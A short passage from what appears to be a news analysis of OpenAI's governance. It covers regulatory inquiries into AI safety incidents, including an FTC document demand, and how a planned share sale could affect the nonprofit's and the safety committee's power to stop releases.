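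Government investigations could reveal more. *OpenAI Report Card* lists an inquiry by the California attorney general's office into the Hugging Face incident. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Investigators could ask what managers told the committee before July and what it did in response, though they might not publish the answers.

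OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its power over the business's directors and that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. A sale would bring in more investors who lose money when a product is late. But the sale might make the committee's powers easier to examine, because OpenAI would probably have to explain in its prospectus who can stop a release.
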